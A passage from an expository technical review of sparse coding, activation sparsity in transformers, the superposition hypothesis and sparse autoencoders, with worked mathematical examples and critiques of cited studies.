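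Liu, Zhen and Liu concluded that all layers use a sparse code, which seems too strong. An index of 0.4 means that $a$ is about 0.6, as it would be if 60 per cent of a layer's units were equally active and the rest were silent. However, they had rescaled the activities to run from 0 to 1, which could give a silent unit a positive value, so the index does not directly measure the share of active units.

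Sparseness tended to increase with layer depth, especially at the last convolutional layer. Shuffling the trained weights or removing ReLU made it decrease with depth instead, so the increase depended on both the learned filters and the activation function. The experiments did not include an untrained network, so it is unclear how much training changed the overall level of sparseness.

### Transformers

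A transformer alternates attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text or image, with feedforward layers, which process each position separately. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured how many hidden units were active in the feedforward layers of T5, a language model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. The units used the ReLU activation function, and a unit counted as active if its output was above zero. About 50 per cent of the units were active before training. After training, an average of 2.7 per cent were active, or roughly 80 of the 3,072 units in a layer, and the share in individual layers ranged from 1.1 to 12.0 per cent.

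In the first layer of a trained T5, every unit responded to at least a few of some 410,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these zeros did not come from dead units. About 93.5 per cent of the units responded to fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens. The other layers were similar, so T5 is sparse in both senses.

In a vision transformer with ReLU, 6.3 per cent of the units were active. Convolutional ResNets were denser, with more than 10 per cent of units active in every layer, and in one kind of layer in another image network the share stayed above 50 per cent. Wider transformers activated a smaller percentage of their units but a larger number of them, so whether they are sparser depends on the measure.

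More recent language models that use a squared version of ReLU show the same pattern. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of activations that were zero in a model with 162 million parameters rose from about 50 to 82 per cent during training. In Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, the share was 92.7 per cent after training.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the largest share of activations that could be set to zero in models with gated layers while preserving at least 99 per cent of the original accuracy. They kept the units with the largest magnitudes until these added up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. With activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and a fraction of 0.8, for example, the rule keeps the first two.

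In the pretrained Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, this share ranged from 44 to 74 per cent. It tended to grow with model size, from 50 per cent in the smallest Gemma model to 74 per cent in the largest, and it also varied from task to task.

| Networks | Source | Units counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Li and colleagues | Above zero | About 50% | 2.7% |
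| Language model with 162 million parameters | *BitSparse* | Not zero | About 50% | 18% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | *BitSparse* | Not zero | Not reported | 7% |
| Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Szatkowski and colleagues | Needed for 99% of accuracy | Not reported | 26–56% |

The last row is weaker evidence of a sparse code than the others because it measures how many units are necessary, and a unit can be active without being necessary. The same rule would discard about half the values even in a random sample from a bell curve centred on zero, while keeping 80 per cent of their total magnitude. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the models tolerated zeros in 28 to 54 per cent of the inputs to these layers, even though no activation function had pushed those inputs towards zero. Some of the tolerance therefore probably reflects how robust large models are in general.

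The claim that activations are sparse is well supported for transformers with ReLU, but a single feedforward layer does not compute those activations by sparse inference. Each hidden unit computes its activity from the layer's input alone, so silencing one unit cannot affect the other units in the layer, whereas in sparse inference it would.

### Sparsity that designers impose

Some networks are sparse because their design requires it. Li and colleagues also built transformers with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ most active units in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 128$, a vision transformer was as accurate as the ordinary version on clean images and more accurate on noisy ones. This result suggests that sparsity can be useful, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces it. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) keeps $k$ of the $n$ channels in a gated layer, so the share of zeros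 is $1-k/n$ by definition.

Another way to make activations sparse is to penalise activity in the loss, as Olshausen and Field did. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with such a penalty averaged fewer than 30 nonzero activations per layer.

Mixture-of-experts models divide a feedforward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few. One Qwen3 model uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token, so about 94 per cent are inactive by design. Routing does not impose sparsity within an expert, but Szatkowski and colleagues found that many activations within this model's experts could also be set to zero without much loss of performance, in a proportion comparable to that in ordinary models.

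### Why do transformers become sparse?

If sparse coding explained why vision transformers are sparse, their sparsity should depend on natural images. Li and colleagues tested whether the training data explained the sparsity. When they assigned every photograph a random label, fewer than 10 per cent of the units in each layer were active after training. The result was the same when they kept the labels but replaced the photographs with random pixels.

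They also trained the network on an endless supply of random images and labels, so that it could not memorise its examples. This made the middle layers denser, but only about 10 to 20 per cent of their units were active, compared with 50 per cent before training. The data therefore affect how sparse the activations are, but sparsity does not require natural images.

Li and colleagues suggest that the start of training is responsible. Let $p_i$ be the total input to an active unit, $a_i$ its activity and $\mathbf{v}_i$ its outgoing weights. If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target $\mathbf{y}$, its slope with respect to $p_i$ is

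$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \mathbf{v}_i\cdot\Big(\sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j - \mathbf{y}\Big)$$

Before training, the outgoing weights are random, with mean zero, and unrelated to each other or the target. Over these random weights, every term averages to zero except $a_i\|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2$, which is positive, so gradient descent tends to reduce the unit's activity. Intuitively, the unit adds noise to the output, and reducing its activity reduces that noise.

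For example, suppose a unit has an activity of 2 and an outgoing weight of either 1 or −1, and the rest of the network overshoots the target by 3. The slope is 5 with the first weight and −1 with the second, an average of 2. Training can therefore push the unit's activity up or down in a particular network, but on average it pushes it down.

The proof covers only the first step of training, because after that the outgoing weights depend on the targets. It explains why sparsity appears early and without natural data, but not why T5 ends up at 2.7 per cent rather than, say, 20.

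Another explanation involves flat minima, settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. A small change to a ReLU unit's incoming weights has no effect as long as the unit's output stays at zero, so sparse networks could be flatter. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) reports that methods based on this connection improved sparsity by a relative 20 to 50 per cent. But these methods also replaced every activation function, so it is harder to attribute the improvement to flatness alone.

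### Noise or energy?

Training with noise can also make a network's activations sparse. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained networks to remove random noise from small colour photographs, or from compact summaries of them produced by another network. The networks had one hidden layer, usually with 10,000 ReLU units, and the loss did not penalise activity. The more noise they added, the fewer units were active for each input, up to a limit. When they trained on the photographs directly, many units developed edge-like or centre-surround filters.

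The effect depends on what ReLU does to noise. If a unit's total input without noise is $-t$, noise sometimes pushes it above zero and produces false activity. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $s$, the average false activity is

$$\int_t^\infty \frac{x-t}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,dx$$

When Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s = 1$ is added to a ReLU unit's total input, the unit's average output is 0.40 if the total without noise is 0, 0.08 if it is −1 and less than 0.01 if it is −2. A unit can therefore block most of the noise by keeping its total input well below zero until a feature it detects is strongly present. In the trained networks, the units' bias terms, which are constants added to their total inputs, became negative. The single-layer networks could stay sparse even after Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise.

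The result also held in a small transformer trained to predict text, with noise added before each feedforward layer. After the noise was gone, its three feedforward layers had 6, 2 and 13 per cent of their units active, compared with 17, 18 and 30 per cent in a model trained without noise. The model trained with noise had no dead units and performed about as well as the other.

Other networks were less successful. AlexNet became sparse mainly because units stopped activating altogether, and its accuracy on new images fell from 82 to about 62 per cent. Symmetric activation functions did not produce sparsity, because noise has less effect on a unit at either end of their range. With one training method, about half the units were active when the network learned from the compact summaries. So noise can cause sparsity, but the architecture and the training method matter too.

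Bricken and colleagues write that networks do not typically become sparse without noise. The sparsity of T5 may not contradict this, because Li and colleagues trained it with dropout, which is a kind of noise. Training T5 without dropout would show whether dropout contributed to its sparsity.

The usual explanation for sparse activity in brains is that it saves energy. Bricken and colleagues cite estimates that about 15 per cent of neurons fire at any given time and that the electrical pulses neurons send use about 20 per cent of the brain's energy. This cannot explain sparsity in ordinary transformers, because their loss does not include energy use and standard hardware does not skip multiplications by zero.

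Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise may also be the main reason for sparse coding in brains, and that lower energy use is an added benefit. Their experiments show that noise can be enough to produce sparse coding in artificial networks, which makes sparsity in a brain weaker evidence for the energy explanation. But brains have to cope with both noise and limited energy, and an experiment that varies only one of these in an artificial network cannot determine which mattered more in evolution.

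### Do single units carry single features?

A unit that responds rarely can still respond to more than one kind of thing. For example, it might be active only for photographs of cats and of car fronts. One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. But units can mix features even when the layer has enough dimensions to keep them separate.

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2023), James Whittington, Will Dorrell and colleagues proved that requiring activity to be nonnegative and limiting the energy used by activity and connection weights pushes units towards representing single features when the features vary independently. Dorrell and colleagues extended the theory in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2025). They found that the effect depends mainly on which combinations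 of feature values occur, and does not require independence.

For example, say two units have to encode two features, $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1. In a separate code, one unit's activity is $x+1$ and the other's is $y+1$. In a mixed code, the activities are $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}+c$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}+c$, where $c$ is the smallest constant that keeps the activities nonnegative. The weights needed to read out the features are equally strong in both codes, so the codes differ only in how much energy their activity uses. The table gives this energy as the sum of squared activities, averaged over the four listed inputs, which are assumed to be equally common.

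| Values of $(x, y)$ that occur | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, both features can be at their lowest at once, so the mixed code needs a large constant to keep activity from going negative. In the second row, they are never both at their lowest, and mixing them takes less activity. The features are uncorrelated in both rows, so being uncorrelated is not enough for the code to separate them.

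The lower-penalty codes in the two rows are also equally sparse. In both, one input activates both units, two activate one unit each, and one activates neither, so each unit is silent for half the inputs. But each unit represents a single feature in the first row and a mixture of features in the second.

Ordinary networks meet only some of these conditions. ReLU prevents negative activity and weight decay penalises large weights, but most losses do not penalise activity, and gated layers allow negative values. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect single-feature units in current language models.

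Even when a unit is selective, the network may not depend on it. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how much more strongly each unit in image classifiers responded to its favourite class than to the others, using

$$\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{rest}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{rest}$ its average for the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then fixed the activity of individual units at a constant value, which removed the information they carried, and measured the loss of accuracy. Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage.

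This weakens the idea that a network's most interpretable units matter most, but it does not show that selective units are useless. If a unit matters for only one class out of a thousand, removing it can reduce overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every example of that class. Other units may also carry the same information. Liu, Zhen and Liu cite the same study as showing that a network can keep more than 90 per cent of its performance after losing half the units in every layer.

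Evidence of sparse firing is therefore not evidence of meaningful units, or vice versa. The vision transformers trained on random pixels had fewer than 10 per cent of their units active, although the images contained no objects or edges to represent. In the separate code in the example, each unit has a clear meaning but is active for half of all inputs.

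## Do networks represent more features than they have neurons?

Most of a layer's neurons can be active even when the features it represents are sparse. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and represents 1,000 features, each as a direction that involves all 100 neurons. If an input contains five of the features, the layer's activity is a weighted sum of five directions, and nearly every neuron is active. We therefore can't tell from the number of active neurons that the other 995 features are absent.

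The superposition hypothesis is that trained networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, so if a network stores 1,000 features in it, some of their directions must overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that networks can tolerate interference if the features are sparse, because few are present at once. The overlaps can also be small. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

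The hypothesis uses the same equation as sparse coding:

$$\mathbf{h} = \sum_i x_i\mathbf{w}_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction and $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's activity. Olshausen and Field similarly wrote an image patch as a weighted sum, but in their equation the neurons' activities are the coefficients rather than the sum.

| | Classical sparse coding | Superposition |
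|---|---|---|
| The sparse values $x_i$ | Activities of neurons | Values of features |
| Their weighted sum | An image patch | The activity of a layer |
| Number of neurons | Often more than the input's dimensions | Fewer than the features |
| Activity of neurons | Sparse | Possibly dense |

Classical sparse coding also proposes a mechanism, in which neurons compete to explain the input. The superposition hypothesis does not require this competition. It claims that features outnumber dimensions (a property) because features are sparse and dimensions are scarce (a cause). The silent neurons in T5 are therefore not evidence for the hypothesis, nor is a lack of silent neurons in a layer evidence against it.

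### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of feature values $\mathbf{x}$. Each value is zero with a chosen probability, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i(x_i - x_i')^2$$

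The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $\mathbf{b}$ holds the bias terms, and $I_i$ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature $i$. Before ReLU, the readout for feature $i$ is

$$\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,x_j + b_i$$

and the sum in the middle is the interference.

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

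In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. If one feature has a value of 1 and the rest are 0, the readouts before the bias are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the positive interference, but it would reduce the correct readout to 0.69. The choice of bias is therefore a tradeoff between false readouts and weakened true ones.

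### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, two features sharing one hidden unit, shows why sparsity matters. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when present its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With weights of 1 and −1, the hidden unit holds $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the features are read out as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

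If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the readouts are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also present, with a value of 0.3, then $h$ is 0.5 and the readouts are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. Errors occur only when both features are present, which has probability $p^2$. In that case, the squared error of each readout averages 1/6, so the expected squared error summed over both readouts is $p^2/3$.

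Alternatively, the network could use the dimension for one feature and always output the average value of the other, $p/2$. The expected squared error is then the variance of the dropped feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. At $p = 0.1$, the expected error is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with dropping a feature. Sharing has the lower error of the two whenever $p$ is below 4/7.

The nonlinearity is essential. The best linear readout of $h$ captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, and its total error equals the error from dropping one feature. With ReLU, the readouts capture about 95 per cent of each feature's variance at $p = 0.1$. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude from a similar example that a feature may still be there even if a linear readout finds it only poorly.

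The calculation compares only two solutions, but training can find others. According to Shi and colleagues, an exact analysis of a version without biases found that both weights can end up near 0.71 if both features are important and often present, so that the hidden unit holds roughly the sum of the two features.

### Which features share a dimension?

As Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance, a feature could have a dimension to itself, share dimensions with others or be missing. They describe the change from one of these outcomes to another as a phase change. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they used

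$$D_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2}{\sum_j(\hat{\mathbf{w}}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_i$ is $\mathbf{w}_i$ scaled to length 1. The result is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/3 for a triangle, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. Trained toy models clustered around such fractions, because their features formed these shapes in separate blocks of dimensions.

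The shapes depend on the details of the model, so they are unlikely to carry over directly to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises. Adam Scherlis and colleagues found a more general condition, which Shi and colleagues review. In a simplified model with a quadratic loss, features share dimensions in the best solution only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Sparse features usually meet this condition.

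*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how much superposition can reduce a network's error. The network has $d$ hidden dimensions and equally important features, each nonzero with probability $p$. Feature values are distributed symmetrically around zero, and the network has no bias terms and uses an odd power, $t^m$, instead of ReLU. The reduction is how far the best weights can lower the squared error compared with always outputting zero.

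Without superposition, the reduction is at most of order $pd$, and the same limit applies to a linear network, whatever directions it uses. With superposition and very rare features, the best reduction is of order $pd^m$ if there are more than $d^m$ features. For $m = 3$, doubling the width then multiplies the reduction by roughly eight instead of two. Intuitively, cubing leaves a correct readout of 1 unchanged but shrinks interference of 0.1 to 0.001.

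The bounds match only when $p$ is below about $1/d^m$, which is one in a thousand for ten dimensions and $m=3$. For more common features, the size of the gain is uncertain. The proof also concerns the best possible weights and does not guarantee that training finds them.

### Recovering sparse features

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when a sparse list of numbers can be worked out from fewer measurements than it has entries. For a layer in superposition, the list holds the feature values, and the measurements are the neurons' activations.

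With the three directions from the sparse coding example, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$, an activity of $(1, 1)$ could mean either that the third feature is present with a value of 1.41 or that the first two are present with a value of 1 each. Only the first explanation is possible if at most one feature can be present at a time, but if two can be present, we can't tell from the activity alone which explanation is correct.

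In general, recovering $K$ active features out of $N$ requires a number of neurons $M$ of about

$$M \approx c\,K\log(N/K)$$

where $c$ is a constant. With a million features and 100 of them active, $K\log(N/K)$ is about 920, so even after multiplying by a moderate constant, the layer needs far fewer than a million neurons. The directions must also roughly preserve the distances between sparse lists, which suitable random directions do. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane do not. They add up to zero, so the layer's activity is the same when all three features are equally strong as when all are absent, and no decoder can tell the two apart.

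The required width also depends on how the features are recovered. The formula assumes a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activity pattern, as sparse inference does. If a layer instead applies one fixed set of weights, the width has to grow almost with the square of $K$, according to a 2026 proof by Nikhil Garg and colleagues that Shi and colleagues report. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the required width for sparse inference and quadruples it for the fixed weights. A researcher might therefore recover features that the network's next layer cannot recover accurately in a single linear step.

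### Why is computing harder than storing?

A network also has to compute new features from those it has stored. Storing features takes few neurons because the same fixed directions work whatever the features mean. If the number of active features stays fixed, the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of features. But to compute new features, the network's weights also have to encode which ones to produce.

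Suppose a network design must be able to output any ordering of a million combinations such as "red and round". Specifying one ordering takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, this requires about 2.3 million weights, or one layer of roughly 1,500 by 1,500. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit turned this kind of argument into a general bound in 2024. Shi and colleagues explain that, for a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision, the width must grow at least roughly as the square root of the number of outputs. The bound applies to a design that has to handle every task in the family, so a network that computes one particular function may need less width.

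Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model that computed the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. But other effects can easily be mistaken for computation in superposition, as a series of experiments in Shi and colleagues' survey shows. Braun and colleagues trained 50 ReLU neurons to apply ReLU to 100 sparse features. The loss was lower than if the network had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that neurons were each helping to compute more than one feature. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up also required the network to reproduce a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

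Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the task without the mixture. With a squared error, it again handled half of the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it shared its 50 neurons among the features, and each feature used five to seven of them. Sparse features and a shortage of neurons were therefore not enough to produce shared computation in this task without a suitable loss.

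Computed features can also appear in a layer without training. Kaarel Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers make every pairwise combination of features readable, so comparing against an untrained network is as important here as it is for sparsity.

### From classification to recoverable features

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine several of these ideas to argue that researchers can recover trained networks' features. They assume that an unknown function $g$ generates each image from a list of variables $\mathbf{z}$, such as which objects are present. The network's own function $f$ then turns the image into activity.

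The argument starts with a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues. Under certain assumptions about the data, if a network reaches the lowest possible classification loss, its activity is a linear function of the variables, $f(g(\mathbf{z})) = \Phi\mathbf{z}$, even though $f$ and $g$ are nonlinear. If $\mathbf{z}$ is also sparse, compressed sensing gives the conditions under which it can be recovered from the activity. Since nobody knows the true variables of real images, Klindt and colleagues propose checking the result by measuring how interpretable the recovered features are.

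The steps do not fit together perfectly. The theorem assumes the network has exactly as many dimensions as there are variables, whereas superposition needs fewer dimensions. It also places the variables on a sphere, where they are usually dense, whereas compressed sensing needs them to be sparse. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. The argument remains a research programme rather than a proof until someone extends the theorem.

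Compressed sensing also assumes that $\Phi$ is known. In a trained network, researchers have to learn the directions and the feature values together, and a good reconstruction does not guarantee that they have found the right directions. The interpretability check further assumes that the true features are easier to understand than mixtures of them, but people's judgements can depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit but "orange" if it is operating systems.

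Klindt and colleagues also tested directly whether representations add up. They gave a vision transformer pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together, and did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat and both. The sum of the activity patterns for the separate objects resembled the pattern for the combined picture. Over ten such examples, this resemblance was significantly greater than that between the patterns for the two separate objects ($p < 10^{-5}$), whereas the pixels showed no significant effect ($p \approx 0.88$).

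This evidence is suggestive, but the baseline is weak. Cosine similarity measures how closely two patterns point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. If each pair among three patterns has a similarity of 0.5, the sum of any two has a similarity of 0.58 to the third, even if the patterns do not combine additively. A stronger test would compare the sum with the patterns produced by pictures of other pairs of objects, and repeat the comparison in an untrained network.

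Adding up feature directions cannot fully explain how networks represent their inputs. A picture of a blue triangle and a red square contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red triangle. If a network simply added up the directions for "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square", its activity would be the same for both. To tell them apart, it must also represent which colour belongs to which shape.

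### The evidence from trained networks

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were an early reason to suspect superposition, but they are weak evidence for it. In the earlier example of a mixed code, both units respond to both features, although the features' directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights led neurons to mix features even though the layer had a dimension for each. The labels people give neurons can also mislead, because Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction show a coherent theme about as often as those that most strongly activate a neuron.

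Word vectors provide better evidence. These are lists of numbers that networks learn to represent words, based on the contexts in which the words occur. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved, under a simple model of how text arises, that the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately the sum of one vector per meaning, weighted by how common each meaning is. The vector for "bank" would be a weighted sum of a vector for the financial meaning and one for the river meaning. Arora's team used sparse coding to recover the separate meanings.

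Klindt and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers asked people to find the word that did not belong in a group chosen by one dimension of the word vectors. People succeeded 57 per cent of the time with ordinary vectors and 71 per cent with sparse codes of the same vectors. So sparse combinations of directions describe word vectors well. But this result concerns single words, and the activity inside a language model also depends on the surrounding text.

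Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The directions for these tokens cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap in the output layer is unavoidable. Whether this overlap affects the model's performance is a more informative question than whether it exists.

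Liu, Liu and Gore studied how loss depends on width in a variant of the toy model, using weight decay to control superposition. With strong weight decay, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss came from those it left out. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, this loss falls with width $m$ as roughly $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. When they pushed the feature vectors towards a length of 1, the network represented all the features, with some overlap between their vectors. The loss was then close to proportional to $1/m$ for a wide range of frequencies, because the average squared overlap is about $1/m$. At the same width, networks with more superposition also had a lower loss.

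In four families of open language models, the loss that Liu, Liu and Gore attribute to width fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width reduces it by about 47 per cent. Token frequencies have an $\alpha$ close to 1. For that value, the toy model predicts a much slower fall when there is little superposition, so the result distinguishes between the model's two versions. But this comparison assumes that tokens are the basic features. As Shi and colleagues note, the analysis covered the output layer but not the layers in between, and other causes of the same exponent remain possible.

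Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition in any layer. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activity and calculated the share $p_i$ of the total activity that each of its features accounts for. The effective number of features per neuron, for $N$ neurons, is then

$$\psi = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad F = e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}$$

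A value of $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models, where the correct value is known, $\psi$ had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, $\psi$ did not rise above 1, possibly because their inputs are not sparse, an explanation that fits the hypothesis.

But the formula weights features by activity, so it can miss rare ones. If 100 features are equally active, $F$ is 100. If one accounts for 90 per cent of the activity and the other 99 share the rest equally, $F$ is about 2.2, although the layer still represents 100 features. With 50 neurons, $\psi$ would then be 0.04, which would suggest no superposition. Any errors the sparse autoencoder makes also affect the measure.

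Bereska and colleagues measured the effective number of features to test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. This is plausible because a small change to the input could activate many overlapping directions whose interference adds up. In toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition were the main cause in general, training a network to resist such attacks should reduce superposition. Instead, after this training, the effective number of features could rise with simple tasks and large networks, and fell with complex tasks or small networks. The link seems real in small models with too few dimensions, but it doesn't hold in general.

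The evidence is therefore strongest where researchers know the features in advance, as in toy models, or can define them, as with tokens. For the inner layers of large networks, superposition is a reasonable hypothesis that explains several findings, but nobody has an independent count of the features.

### Curved and multidimensional features

Counting features also requires deciding what one feature is. Under the hypothesis, a feature is usually a single direction, along which activity can be stronger or weaker. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues objected that some concepts in language models occupy several dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite later evidence that some quantities vary along curves.

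The days of the week show why a single direction can represent a feature poorly. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, so a circle represents the order of the days better than a line. Day number $d$ could have the coordinates $\cos(2\pi d/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi d/7)$. We could count this representation as one circular feature, as two linear features that always occur together, or as seven features, one for each day. A layer with five neurons would have more features than neurons only if we counted each day as a feature.

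Defenders of superposition reply that the hypothesis needs only some features to be linear, so a few exceptions do not refute it. Features could also occupy small, overlapping groups of dimensions instead of single directions. Klindt and colleagues point to extensions of compressed sensing that allow recovery from curved structures. Superposition can also produce circles. When Prieto and colleagues trained toy models on correlated features in 2026, some of the directions formed rings, so a ring in a network could be one circular feature or several linear ones.

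These replies preserve the general idea but make its central claim less precise. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature and preferred to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since testing it would require training ever larger networks. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to specify the type of feature, the decoder and the acceptable error before they count features.

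### Comparing networks

If superposition is common, it also affects how researchers compare networks with each other and with brains. A standard method, representational similarity analysis, measures how similar a network's activity is for every pair of inputs, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in another network. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, proved that for independent features of equal variance and average zero, the score depends only on how the features overlap in each network:

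$$\text{similarity} \approx \frac{\sum_{ij}G^a_{ij}G^b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(G^a_{ij})^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(G^b_{ij})^2}}$$

where $G^a_{ij}$ is the overlap between the directions of features $i$ and $j$ in network $a$. Another common method, centred kernel alignment, gives the same result.

Suppose two networks each store the same four features in two dimensions as opposite pairs. One pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both networks have the same information about any single feature, but their similarity by this formula is only 0.5. If the directions are random and the features greatly outnumber the neurons, the expected similarity is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, it is about 0.09, even though both networks represent the same features.

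Similarity scores can rank pairs of networks wrongly. In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than two heavily compressed networks that shared all of them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks, or a network and a brain area, have learned different features.

Liu, Issa and colleagues then looked for the same distortion in real image networks. They used sparse autoencoders to recover features from two networks, DINO and CLIP, and tried to predict one network's activity from the other. For most pairs of networks and layers, the recovered features gave better predictions than the raw activity did, as expected under superposition. But they had trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct each network's activity from the other's, which directly rewards features that predict well across networks. The recovered features were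 also nonlinear, and there were twice as many of them as neurons. Training a dense nonlinear code of the same size on the same objective would show how much of the improvement depends on sparse features.

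## Do sparse autoencoders show that networks use a sparse code?

Nobody has an independent list of the features in a large network, so researchers try to find them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe a layer's activity on each input as a combination of a few directions from a large set. A successful SAE could mean three different things. The layer's activity may have a sparse description. This description may also be unique, so that other runs and methods would find the same directions. And the network itself may compute with those directions. Each claim needs its own evidence, and sparse activity inside the SAE supports none of them by itself, because the SAE's training enforces it.

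### How a sparse autoencoder works

To train an SAE, researchers run a trained network on many inputs and record the activity of one layer, leaving the network unchanged. The SAE is a small separate network with one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the recorded one. Researchers call its hidden units latents, to keep them apart from the features that the network really represents. An encoder turns the recorded activity $\mathbf{h}$ into latent activities $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder turns these into an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ of the original:

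$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_d\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_d, \qquad L = \|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary, with one direction for each latent. Training adjusts the weights and the biases $\mathbf{b}$ to reduce the loss $L$, which is the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on activity.

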